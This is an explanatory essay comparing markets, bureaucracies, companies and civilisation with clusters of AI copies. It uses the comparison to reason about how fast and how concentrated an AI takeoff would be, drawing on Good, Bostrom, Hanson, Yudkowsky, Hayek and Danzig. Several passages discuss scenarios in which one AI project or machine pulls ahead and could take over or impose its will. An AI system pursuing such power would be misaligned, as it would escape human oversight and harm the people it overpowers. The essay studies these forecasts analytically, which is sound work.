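# Human collective intelligence, networks of machines, and the speed and structure of AI takeoff

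## What is being compared, and what takeoff means

Takeoff means the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. No takeoff has yet finished, so people who want to know how long one would last, and whether one system or many would lead, reason from brains, institutions, markets and whole civilisations, which already solve hard problems on a large scale.

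Takeoff is usually measured from AGI (artificial general intelligence), an AI system about as capable as a typical person across most mental tasks, to superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human ability across nearly all of them. Both definitions leave unclear what counts as one system. The same ambiguity applies to a company, which is a single legal entity made up of thousands of people. An AI service that answers a million customers at once could be counted as one mind or as a million, and forecasts of takeoff vary considerably depending on the choice.

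### The levels of comparison

The oldest comparison is with the brain. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician Irving John Good (1965) put the human cortex at about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections. Good expected computers to have a pulse rate perhaps a million times that of neurons, but still thought a superhuman machine would probably have to do an enormous number of things at once, as a brain does. Good added that a machine with reliable parts might get by with less, because neurons are unreliable and the brain uses some of its bulk for redundancy.

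One level up, in an institution, the parts are people. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists aggregation as one way an institution might outdo an individual, since many people, as in a large accounting firm, can get through more mental work in a given time than one person can. *Are corporations superintelligent*, an explainer on the web forum LessWrong, notes that a company can design every part of a smartphone but can't write an operating system in one minute, however many people it hires. Institutions can even be slow compared with their own staff. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a chain store. The chain reacts at the speed of the nearest employee, and any cleverness it adds comes from procedures that people set up months or years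 earlier.

A market has no procedures of that kind and nobody in charge. Traders act on what they each know, and prices carry a summary of that knowledge to everyone else. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that AI agents might one day coordinate in this way, through auctions and price signals, with results that no single participant understands.

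The last two levels, both inside the machine room, are the chips in a cluster (a large set of computer chips with fast connections between them) and the copies of a model that run on those chips.

| Level | What one part can do alone | What passes between the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in a brain | Nothing anyone would call thinking | Electrical and chemical signals |
| People in an institution | Most jobs, one at a time | Speech, documents, orders |
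| Traders in a market | Decide what to buy and sell | Bids, offers, prices |
| Chips in a cluster | A share of the arithmetic behind one answer | Intermediate numbers, at very high rates |
| Copies of a model | A whole task from start to finish | Text and files, sometimes stored memory |

The middle column groups chips with neurons and copies with people. Confusing chips with copies leads to errors in many arguments about takeoff.

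### One model on many chips, and many copies of one model

A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, plus instructions for the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. The largest models do not fit on a single chip, so engineers split the weights into pieces and put one on each chip. For every word the model writes, each chip does its share of the multiplication and passes the result to neighbouring chips. Together the chips produce one stream of words, and none of them computes a separate answer that could conflict with another's.

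Loading the same weights on a second set of chips creates a second copy of the model. The two copies start out identical, but each has its own task and its own running text, so after an hour of work they have different information. To cooperate, one has to write something down and the other has to read it. Cooperation also requires dividing the job, combining the results and resolving contradictions. All this effort is the coordination cost, which people who work together in an office also face.

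Suppose a company doubles its chips. It can train and run a larger model, which may do each task better. It can run its current model on more hardware and get the same answers sooner, up to a limit, because some steps have to wait for others. Or it can run twice as many copies of that model. Genewein and colleagues say that more instances of the same system do not make any one of them more intelligent, though they might be enough to staff large organisations of digital workers that are collectively far more capable.

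People confuse networks of chips with groups of minds in both directions. The number of minds can't be inferred from the number of chips in a cluster, because a big model needs many chips to run at all, while one set of chips can often serve many separate conversations at once. Nor does the slowness of committees imply that very large models must be slow in the same way. Chips do lose time passing numbers around, but that delay comes from cables and layout and has little in common with what slows a committee.

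The line between an individual and a group is less sharp for AI copies than for people. Copies can share a complete memory, or average the weight changes from their learning, so that each ends up with what the others learned. No human team can do that, and at some point the word "group" begins to fit poorly.

### A test for collective intelligence

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems better than its best member could alone. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, wrote this down as an inequality before they tried it on a social network of over two million AI agents (an agent is a copy that pursues a task over many steps with tools). Let *fᵢ*(*x*) be the result that member *i* gets alone on problem *x*. Let *g* be the result that all *n* members get together under an interaction structure *I*, which covers matters such as who reads whom. The group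 has collective intelligence when

*g*(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ, *I*) > max *fᵢ*(*x*)

where the maximum runs over all the members.

The test is hard because the group must beat its best member. If the best of ten students scores 70 alone and the others score 40, a joint paper that scores 65 fails, although it beats nine of the ten. A group that identifies its best member and copies that member's answer only ties. Adding more members, or better ones, does not guarantee a pass. As Li and colleagues point out, agents that never read each other's output amount to *n* separate agents, however good each one is.

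The result depends heavily on the scale of measurement, which the inequality doesn't specify. Every large accounting firm completes more tax returns per week than its best accountant, but many firms would probably fail the test if it measured the hardest single problem anyone there can solve. People who call groups "smarter" often use evidence about how much work groups do to draw conclusions about how difficult that work is. Li and colleagues also require the group to succeed without a predefined hierarchy or protocol. This requirement suits a study of spontaneous cooperation, but comparisons with institutions have to drop it because it would rule out most companies and every army.

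### From one machine to a collective

Good had a single machine in mind. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. "Intelligence explosion" now covers any takeoff driven by feedback, in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI.

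B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man would be pointless, since there is an easier and more usual way to make human brains. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, though he gave no calculation for that figure. His reply is an early claim about takeoff, that the gap between human-level and ultraintelligent machines is small.

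Good had described one route to superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed four: superhuman computers, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that person and computer count as one superhuman mind, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge thought the Internet, as a joint tool of humans and machines, might reach superhuman intelligence first. As evidence, he suggested that the computer systems of the day would break under their own complexity if the people who ran them could not draw on the "group mind" of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

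Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* named each kind of advantage. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves with more of them or better organisation. A quality superintelligence, even one no faster than a human, can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. The company with twice the chips was choosing among roughly these. Vinge had already distinguished speed from quality by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of its own time, would ever arrive at a human insight.

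In theory, making one mind faster looks better than adding more minds. *Superintelligence 5* lists the handicaps of a collective: the task has to be divisible, the members have to communicate, and no member works any faster. A person who thinks and acts ten times as fast finds a fact online in a tenth of the time, whereas ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. The obvious objection is that ten people know different things and try different approaches. The guide answers that one fast mind could try different approaches in turn. That is true of approaches the mind can think of, but it is less clear that speed can replace what ten people have learned from ten different lives.

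Bostrom also held that each form could eventually build the others, so that in the long run they can all do the same things. This doesn't settle the dispute about takeoff, which is over how long that would take.

Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, companies come closest to the collective one, but they don't qualify because he reserves the term for systems that vastly outperform any present-day group across many domains. That standard uses the early twenty-first century as its baseline. Bostrom allowed that humanity today might count as approaching superintelligence if the baseline were the Pleistocene.

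Genewein and colleagues also worry that the bar moves, so they fix it. In their June 2026 report, revised that November, AGI matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must reliably outperform, on virtually all tasks, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and culture of 2010. It should also take no more than about a tenth of the time. They set a date because experts with no limit on their tools could first build a superintelligence and then let it solve the problem.

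Good's definition required only a machine that beats the cleverest person. Genewein and colleagues instead compare superintelligence with a group about the size of a research field or a large corporation. The superintelligence may also be a group, since they allow that a single one could consist of millions of instances. They set the bar high partly to avoid having to say where an individual stops and a collective begins.

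This matters for how long takeoff lasts. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level copies running at many times human speed would already amount to superintelligence. Some of the progress from human-level AI to superintelligence could then come from buying more chips. How much depends on whether the copies work well together, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether near-identical copies can gain from each other as human specialists do.

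### Speed and structure

A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts many years or decades, but usage varies. Barnett (2020) found that people who argued over "fast" and "slow" often meant different things, and collected about a dozen definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*. Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff by this definition would involve far faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

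In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published in Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra measures the speed of takeoff by progress in physical technology. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, would fit into one calendar year once AI has taken over all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI research will speed itself up through software alone until, within months, AI is vastly superhuman. Technologies that would have taken humans centuries would then arrive in months, weeks or days. People who expect a slower takeoff think the feedback loop also requires physically automating everything that goes into making AI, which would take longer but still transform the world within years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, only somewhat faster research or an escape from stagnation.

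The structure of a takeoff is separate from its speed. A takeoff is local if one project leaves the rest of the world behind, and distributed if many firms and systems stay roughly level as they advance. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a local takeoff in a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who did not believe that one project could pull so far ahead. Barnett points out that Hanson thought machine intelligence could make the economy double in months, with the growth spread across many projects. That would be a fast, distributed takeoff, although some people classed Hanson's view as slow because he rejected a local one. A slow, local takeoff, such as a government programme holding its lead for thirty years, has few advocates.

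The AI researcher Richard Ngo now prefers to ask first about the structure of takeoff, on a scale from one organisation in one country to many organisations in many countries. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* agrees that structure matters but says the discussion lacks clarity. The scale combines the number of organisations with the number of countries, so five rival firms in the same country fit neither end.

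The speed of takeoff is distinct from its structure but can affect it. Cotra explains that if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading country can probably impose its will on the others. In a slow takeoff, the same six months might give it very little advantage.

### Five views

Hardly anything in Good's argument depends on the designer being a machine. Companies can also work on building better companies, and for centuries they have done things no single person could, without causing an intelligence explosion. Anyone who expects an explosion from AI but not from companies needs a reason that applies only to AI.

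There are five views of how AI compares with human collective intelligence. The first is that markets and bureaucracies are already artificial intelligences, and people have lived among them for a long time. The second is that civilisation gets smarter while individual minds mostly do not, because knowledge and skill build up over generations beyond what any one person could invent. The third, which Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson leads to, is that one machine mind could outdo a civilisation. The fourth is that groups do the important work, but the group that matters is a cluster of AI copies in a data centre, which would amount to a fast civilisation. The fifth, which partly resembles Vinge's idea of networks and their users, is that the next leap will be social and humans will share in it.

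Much of the disagreement is about facts, some of which can be studied. Did humans pull ahead of other animals through better brains or through shared culture? How much faster does research go with more minds, or with faster ones? When do human groups do better than their best members, and when do groups of AI agents do better than a single agent? If AI began to improve very quickly, would the gains stay inside one project or spread through the economy?

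## The view that markets and bureaucracies are already artificial intelligences

The first of the five views is that AI is the newest machine of the same kind as markets and bureaucracies, and that it will change the world in roughly the way they did. A market combines scraps of information from many people into a price that no participant worked out. A tax office takes in forms and issues decisions. Both handle far more information than one person could hold, and both are artificial in the literal sense that humans invented them.

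### A shortage of tin

The classic account of how a market processes information comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) holds that the facts a planner would need never exist in one place. Experts could perhaps gather the scientific facts, but many useful facts concern a particular place at a particular moment, such as a machine that is not fully used or a steamer about to sail half empty. People on the spot know these facts, and their knowledge soon goes out of date. Statistics can't replace this knowledge, because compiling them means ignoring the small differences that made it useful.

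So the person on the spot should decide, but that person also has to fit the decision to everyone else's without following events all over the world. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer, either because a source of supply has gone or because someone has found a new use for it. The cause makes no difference to the users of tin.

Suppose a tin mine closes. Its customers bid for tin from other mines, and the price rises everywhere. The owner of a cannery on another continent has heard nothing about the mine but sees the new price and finds that glass jars are now cheaper than tinned cans. A solder maker has no good substitute, so it pays the higher price. As canneries buy more glass, its price rises too, and someone who has never bought tin starts to use less glass. The remaining tin goes mostly to the people who will pay the most for it.

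Hayek wrote that tens of thousands of people make adjustments like these without anyone giving an order, and that perhaps only a handful of them know the cause. He thought it just conceivable that a single mind with all the information could have reached the same solution. Even that mind would need something like prices, because it could not rework the whole plan whenever something small changed.

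A market easily passes the test for collective intelligence on this task, since no trader could reallocate the world's tin alone and even the best would score close to zero. But the task suits a market unusually well because it breaks up into small decisions that people can make with local knowledge and a single price, and it doesn't require anyone to have a new idea. The solution is also good only when measured in money, since a rich buyer with a frivolous use for tin can outbid a poor buyer with an urgent one.

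### Limited minds and large organisations

Herbert Simon, who studied public administration and helped write some of the first AI programs, was concerned more with people's limited ability to think problems through than with their limited knowledge, which was Hayek's subject. People lack the time and memory to compare all their options, so they settle for one that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. They build organisations to cope with a world too complicated for any one of them. Each official attends to a small part of it and passes on a summary.

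Simon thought that bureaucracies make choices about goals rather than simply carrying out orders. One of his examples was the Work Projects Administration, a Depression-era US agency that had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. No formula gives the right trade-off between the two. Officials at every level of such an agency keep facing the same kind of choice, and they settle it case by case. A faster computer would not remove the choice, because the difficulty is deciding what to aim for.

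### What a price, a form and a language model have in common

In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, Richard Danzig (2022), a former US Navy secretary, argues that all three systems are reductionist and correlative. They are reductionist because they accept information only in a narrow format, such as prices for markets, ticked boxes on forms for bureaucracies, and pixels for machines. They are correlative because they find patterns without knowing the causes, much as anyone can use a barometer without understanding why rain tends to follow when it falls. Johannes Kepler spent four years fitting curves to the orbits of the planets before he found that ellipses worked, and Isaac Newton explained why about two-thirds of a century later. For Danzig, markets and junior officials only ever find patterns, as Kepler did, and don't explain them. The same was true of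 machine learning at the time, which had learned to translate by matching the European Union's documents in several languages, without linguists.

Danzig's point about narrow inputs has held up better than his point about causes. He wrote in January 2022 that only humans have insight into causes. AI agents now routinely find faults in programs by changing one thing, running the program again and checking the result, which is hard to describe as only pattern matching.

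Complexity scientists call this sort of reduction a coarse-graining, a description that keeps some features of a complicated thing and drops the rest. Macaques, for example, exchange signals of submission that give the troop a rough ranking of who would win a fight, so no monkey has to remember every past encounter. The price of tin is a coarse-graining of everything that makes tin scarce, and nobody can tell from the price alone that a particular mine has closed.

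The details that a coarse-graining leaves out can cost somebody money. Merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting each load. This helped honest traders, but it also helped the owners of the grain elevators (the storehouses that bought from farmers), who could mix just enough good grain into poor grain to lift the whole lot into a better grade. The farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how.

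Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, that language models belong in the same category as markets and bureaucracies. Training turns an enormous body of human writing into a statistical summary that users can draw on to produce new text. A model is a cultural technology because, like print or a library, it gives people access to what others have written. It is also a social technology because it reorganises that material, much as a market reorganises what traders know. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants.

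Farrell and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to think of language models as intelligent agents, and that making them larger will not turn them into agents. People observe a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and invent new goals. Markets, libraries and language models can only organise and pass on what people have produced.

This argument is strongest for a model on its own, but companies now give models tools, a memory and a task, and the resulting agents observe their surroundings and change their plans. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle match the human abilities, since brains have them, but in 2025 they thought every existing system was very far from doing so. The comparison with prices is also loose. Prices and language models both summarize information and discard some of it, but a language model can also write computer programs,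 which a price can't. For takeoff, such abilities matter more than the similarity.

### A singularity in the past

Vinge expected the singularity, a change so rapid that it transforms human life, to follow from superhuman intelligence. On this view, it began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, which required steam engines but also new ways to organise strangers on a huge scale, through national markets, standard measures, official statistics and large offices full of files. In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, the economic historian Brad DeLong calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow-AI" systems. He credits the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, less to individual genius than to a well-designed network of laboratories, purchasing offices and military commands.

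On this view, AI continues the same long upheaval, and much depends on how it interacts with existing institutions. Some enthusiasts hope it will fix bureaucracy by carrying orders from the top to millions of obedient agents without distortion. China's leaders have long had to deal with distorted information. They judge provincial officials partly on economic statistics, and the officials have learned to make the statistics look better. If the leaders switch to reports from a language model, the same officials will still write many of the documents it summarises, and it is hard to say whether the leaders or the officials would gain.

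Even the clear successes may have hidden drawbacks. Differences in vocabulary between the US armed services cause enough confusion that the Defense Department runs a programme to standardise terms. Language models are very good at translating one office's jargon into another's. But some differences in wording reflect real differences in how the services work, and a smooth translation could hide these until an operation goes wrong.

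If this view is right, takeoff should be distributed, because thousands of organisations will adopt AI at different rates and for their own purposes. Danzig expected markets to adopt it sooner than bureaucracies, and reported that machines already initiated about three-quarters of American stock trades. The view is much less definite about speed. Danzig thinks machine intelligence will spread faster than markets or bureaucracies did. Societies developed controls on those over centuries, often after a disaster, as when the crash of 1929 led to the Securities and Exchange Commission. He expects societies to have far less time for reflection now. Hanson's forecast of very fast growth also rests on a comparison with earlier economic transformations.

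Danzig does give a reason to doubt that one machine could suddenly take over. Intelligence is useless without information, and even a superintelligence would need fresh data about the people and weapons it meant to control. Bureaucracies get such data by ordering people to supply it, and markets by rewarding them for it. The builders of machines have mostly had to simulate data or collect data that others had already produced. Hayek's case against the planning board applies here almost unchanged. The need for data is an obstacle, though Danzig expected it to shrink as more devices go online. It also matters more for running an economy than for improving AI software, because much of the information needed to improve the software is already on the developer's own computers.

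### Is a company a superintelligence?

If institutions are artificial intelligences, superintelligence may be nothing new. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared the imagined runaway AI to modern capitalism, because each pursues one goal, paperclips or money, and ignores everything else that people value. The blogger Scott Alexander disliked Chiang's article but thought this was a good point. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), he grouped companies, future superintelligences and evolution together as non-human optimisers. But such optimisers are not necessarily very capable. Evolution has produced eyes and brains, but it can take thousands of generations to make a single improvement.

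The main objection is that companies beat individuals only on certain kinds of work. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an explainer that presents Yudkowsky's side, sorts tasks by whether many people can work on them at once. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had needed to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than to enter the best player on its staff, who would have lost to the world champion. The explainer argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse at it than their smartest employee.

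Arbital also cites the chess game that Garry Kasparov won against a crowd who chose their moves together over the internet. The game is weaker evidence than it looks because Kasparov was not in the crowd, so the crowd may have played better than any of its members and still lost.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, tried to estimate how far numbers can help. In the toy model in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, each person suggests one idea, its quality comes at random from a bell curve with an average of 100, and the team keeps the best. The best idea averages about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand. (Miles gives the standard deviation of the curve as 20, but his results fit a value of about 10.) In general, if *n* people make independent suggestions with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected quality of the best one is at most

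*μ* + *σ*√(2 ln *n*)

The square root of a logarithm grows extremely slowly. With a standard deviation of 10, seven billion people would reach about 164, roughly thirty points more than the team of a thousand, even though the group is seven million times as large.

Real companies probably do worse than this, because colleagues' ideas tend to be similar rather than independent, and because somebody has to recognise the best one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake. Miles says the move pretty much won the game, and he doubts that a company of human Go players would have chosen it even if someone had suggested it.

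For takeoff, the important difference between companies and AI is how far each can improve itself. Good's argument needs a system that can redesign whatever does its thinking. A company can hire other people and change its procedures, but it can't change how a human brain works. Most companies don't even try easier improvements. Arbital notes that very few run internal prediction markets, perhaps because the results embarrass managers. In these markets, staff bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. AI software might improve its own algorithms as well as run faster and copy itself. This could explain why AI might set off an intelligence explosion when companies never have.

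### The best reply

The strongest reply is that an institution's best idea may be one that even its best member could not have had alone. In Miles's model, nobody improves anyone else's suggestion, but people in companies and laboratories do this routinely, using instruments and records that others left them. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* argues that people give individuals too much credit for scientific progress. If so, many famous insights were the last step of a long joint effort, and the people who took that step might have failed without the earlier work.

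A reader commenting on *Are corporations superintelligent* suggests that many human-level minds could interact to emulate a greater one. This is correct in principle, because enough clerks passing slips of paper by fixed rules could carry out any computation, including whatever goes on in a superhuman mind. But they would be extremely slow, and no firm is organised like that.

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* treats organisations as intelligent because they have goals and a lot of power to achieve them. It reports that Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher who takes the opposing view, did not count them as intelligent because they are less versatile than a human being. That objection seems weak for a large firm, which can do most things its employees can do by assigning the work to the right person. A better objection is that organisations are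 slow, at least while every decision has to pass through a person.

Miles assumed for simplicity that corporations use no AI, because otherwise the problem becomes recursive. The recursive case is the interesting one for takeoff. When some of a company's members are AI systems, its best member improves with every new model, and human reaction times slow the company down only where a person has to approve something. A company could become superintelligent this way, but it would do so because of the machines, which gives considerable support to the view that companies were not superintelligent to begin with.

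Some of the dispute is about what standard a superintelligence must meet. A commenter on AI Impacts' page proposed that it should be "instrumentally efficient", meaning that no human can find a better way to reach its goals. A good chess program meets this standard in chess, because when its move looks like a mistake to a human player, the human has almost certainly missed something. Companies don't meet it, since their share prices often jump when they sack a chief executive whom investors had considered a mistake for years. Another commenter answered that efficiency is always relative to somebody. A company may look clumsy beside a market, which draws on many more people, but a future institution could still outwit the small group that once tried to constrain it.

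People who call companies superhuman are right about work that many people can divide up and check piece by piece, such as designing an airliner or auditing a bank. On such work, an AI that merely beats the cleverest individual would still be far behind existing institutions. Their critics are right about tasks in which each step has to wait for the one before, and about tasks that depend on a single judgement that nobody else can assess, like a move in Go. Scientific research involves both kinds of work. Thousands of people can run experiments at the same time, but someone still has to see what the results mean, and colleagues may take years to agree that the explanation is right.

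## The view that civilisation, not any single mind, gets smarter

The economy has been growing for thousands of years, even as individual companies come and go. Robin Hanson and the AI researcher François Chollet both think that self-improvement happens in this larger system of tools, skills and institutions. In their view, an AI system would be one more contributor, and any speed-up would appear across the economy instead of inside one machine. But Hanson thinks world output could one day double every few weeks, while Chollet expected progress to continue at roughly its old pace.

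### Many small improvements

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two men argued about this in 2008, along with some later exchanges. "Foom" was their word for a fast, local takeoff. Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%.

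Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for making tools. Its staff use each better tool to improve the others, keep the best inventions to themselves, and start competing only when they can undersell everybody in most industries. Douglas Engelbart came closest to carrying out this plan in real life. He saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Their tools had not made them radically productive, even at improving their tools. Hanson argues that a few key insights are never enough, because a useful tool also needs thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

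Hanson made the same point about cities. New York is extremely valuable because of how its people and businesses fit together, and nobody fully understands why it works. He imagined geniuses who discover a mathematical theory of cities, build a perfect one and use the profits to conquer the world. Nobody worries about this, because a good city depends on getting many details right, and no planner knows enough to redesign them all at once. Hanson thinks minds also depend on too many details for anyone to redesign at once.

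Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is more like a car, a machine that has a design and does a particular job. He found the comparison with Engelbart flabbergasting. He cared about how quickly a project's output feeds back into whatever is doing the work, and a computer mouse does very little to improve its user's brain.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what a mind mostly consists of. In the 1980s Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, an early self-improving program, and concluded from it that programs learn slowly because they have so little knowledge. He then started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson found Lenat's reasoning plausible. If ability is mostly accumulated knowledge, a project with a brilliant new design would still start with almost no knowledge and have to catch up with the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought Cyc's knowledge was fake. He suggested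 replacing all its English words with random labels to see what the program could still do, a change that would not affect how well a chess program plays.

Language models partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, since the models' developers did not type in facts. But the models got most of their knowledge from human writing, and they need far more hardware than the 2 GHz processor on which Yudkowsky expected the first working prototype to run. Hanson was right that content matters a great deal, but the need for content doesn't necessarily keep the gains spread out. Much of the world's written knowledge is online, where one project can copy it in bulk, although its rivals can copy it too.

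### Three eras of growth

Hanson's case for smooth progress also relies on diminishing returns. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement to one does little for the whole. *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) extends this argument to the world economy, which has more interacting parts than anything else people have made and so ought to improve most smoothly of all. The world economy grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and no single technology changed the growth figures much.

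Over longer periods, though, the growth rate has jumped. In the roughly two million years before farming, the human population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million, doubling about every quarter of a million years. Farming populations then doubled about every 900 years, and since the Industrial Revolution world output has come to double about every 15 years.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings in the era |
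|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | Uncertain | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

If the next jump is like one of the last two, growth will become 60 to 250 times as fast, which would cut a doubling time of 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's article gives a shorter range, a week to a month, and doesn't explain the difference. The shorter range probably comes from his earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000). There he put the underlying doubling time of the industrial era at 6.3 years and thought the economy was still in the middle of a long transition towards it. Dividing 6.3 years by 250 and by 60 gives 9 days and 38 days.

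For that paper Hanson fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output, most of which economists had worked out from population. One model simply adds up the eras, each growing at its own constant rate, so that a fast new sector stays almost invisible until it outgrows the old one. The other model allows a transition to be sharp or gradual. If *x* is the output of the old way of life and *y* the output of the new one, total output is

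(*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*)

When *a* is 1, this is the plain sum. A higher value makes the switch sharper, and a value near zero makes it very slow. In Hanson's best fit, *a* is 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. For industry, it is only 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and better industry improved farming.

The choice of model greatly changes the forecast. With the plain sum, the next doubling time is about 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on which past speed-up repeats. The longer times appear because this model needs an extra era, with a doubling time of 58 years, to fit the slow start of industry. With the other model, which Hanson prefers, the next doubling time is between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The two models fit the past about equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, so the data give little basis for choosing between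 their forecasts.

Hanson also tried both models on data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it placed the transition to industry too late.

The eras are open to doubt. Hanson concedes in *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that the data on foragers and early farmers are pretty poor, and his figures for the whole period before 10,000 BC come from two population estimates. Open Philanthropy describes the same history as growth that has, on average, sped up as the economy grew. If that acceleration was continuous, there were no separate jumps, and a factor of 60 to 250 means very little. In a forum discussion, *does economic history point toward a singularity*, a participant who had written a paper full of equations on the question doubted that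 fancy mathematics gave more insight than "hand-wavy verbal debate", because the data are so bad. The data do show that growth rates have changed enormously before, which makes another change hard to rule out, but they are much too weak to support a forecast expressed in weeks.

### Why the whole economy might speed up

A jump this large needs a cause that affects nearly everything. Farming, mining, energy and transport each make up a small part of a rich economy, so even a perfect technology for one of them wouldn't be enough. Labour is different because about two-thirds of all income in rich countries goes directly to wages. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, which are computer models built from detailed scans of particular human brains. Firms could make such workers much faster than parents and schools can produce human ones, and the workers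 would become cheaper as quickly as computers do. Faster economic growth would also lead to more work on improving computers.

None of this requires a machine smarter than a person. AI developers have used a different method from brain scanning, but the argument about labour applies to any machine that can do most human jobs.

Such growth would be very fast but still distributed. If the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within about three years of the first unusual growth figures, and it might grow a million-fold within two more. Hanson expects many people to share in this growth because each past jump spread its gains more equally than the one before. The first humans left other apes with almost nothing, but peoples who came late to farming or industry could copy the pioneers and gain a great deal.

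When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011, an audience member asked whether faster improvement would make a local takeoff more likely. Hanson agreed that it would, other things being equal, but said that a project's speed matters relative to everyone else's. If the world economy doubled every month, a year would be a long time, since output would grow about four-thousand-fold. The questioner objected that the economy would probably not be doubling monthly when the first AI was passing through the human range. This is a serious gap in Hanson's argument, because very fast growth elsewhere can keep a runaway project in check only once machine labour is widespread, and the project might start before then.

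### Choosing which past to compare

Hanson's method works only if AI belongs in the same series as farming and industry. Yudkowsky complained in 2012 that arguments like this turn into "reference class tennis", in which each side has a favourite set of past cases and cannot persuade the others to adopt it. Hanson's comparison leads him to expect a crowded, competitive economy of machines. The futurist Ray Kurzweil compares AI with technologies that have improved at a steady exponential rate, and expects them to go on benefiting humanity. Someone who compares it with natural selection expects a fight for survival. Yudkowsky himself compares it with the origin of life and the arrival of human minds, which suggest a much sharper break than any of these.

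Yudkowsky accepts that past cases are the best guide to familiar kinds of project, where planners are usually too optimistic. But he distrusts a trend once its cause has changed. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, came from engineers whose brains all ran at the same speed. If engineers thought a million times faster, he would expect technology to improve faster than the past trend.

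Hanson replied in 2013 that he had never claimed to have the one true analogy. He thinks similarity depends on the purpose: a hammer and a mask may have the same colour and texture, which matters to someone decorating a wall but not to someone packing a toolkit. For a sudden rise in the world's general abilities, he trusts the concepts of growth economics, because many researchers have tried them on other cases. Dozens of factors have come and gone over the last few million years, but growth has jumped only three times, so he doubts that one new factor, such as AIs that can redesign themselves, would be enough to cause another jump. Earlier in the debate, though, he had put the chance that this pattern of jumps would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

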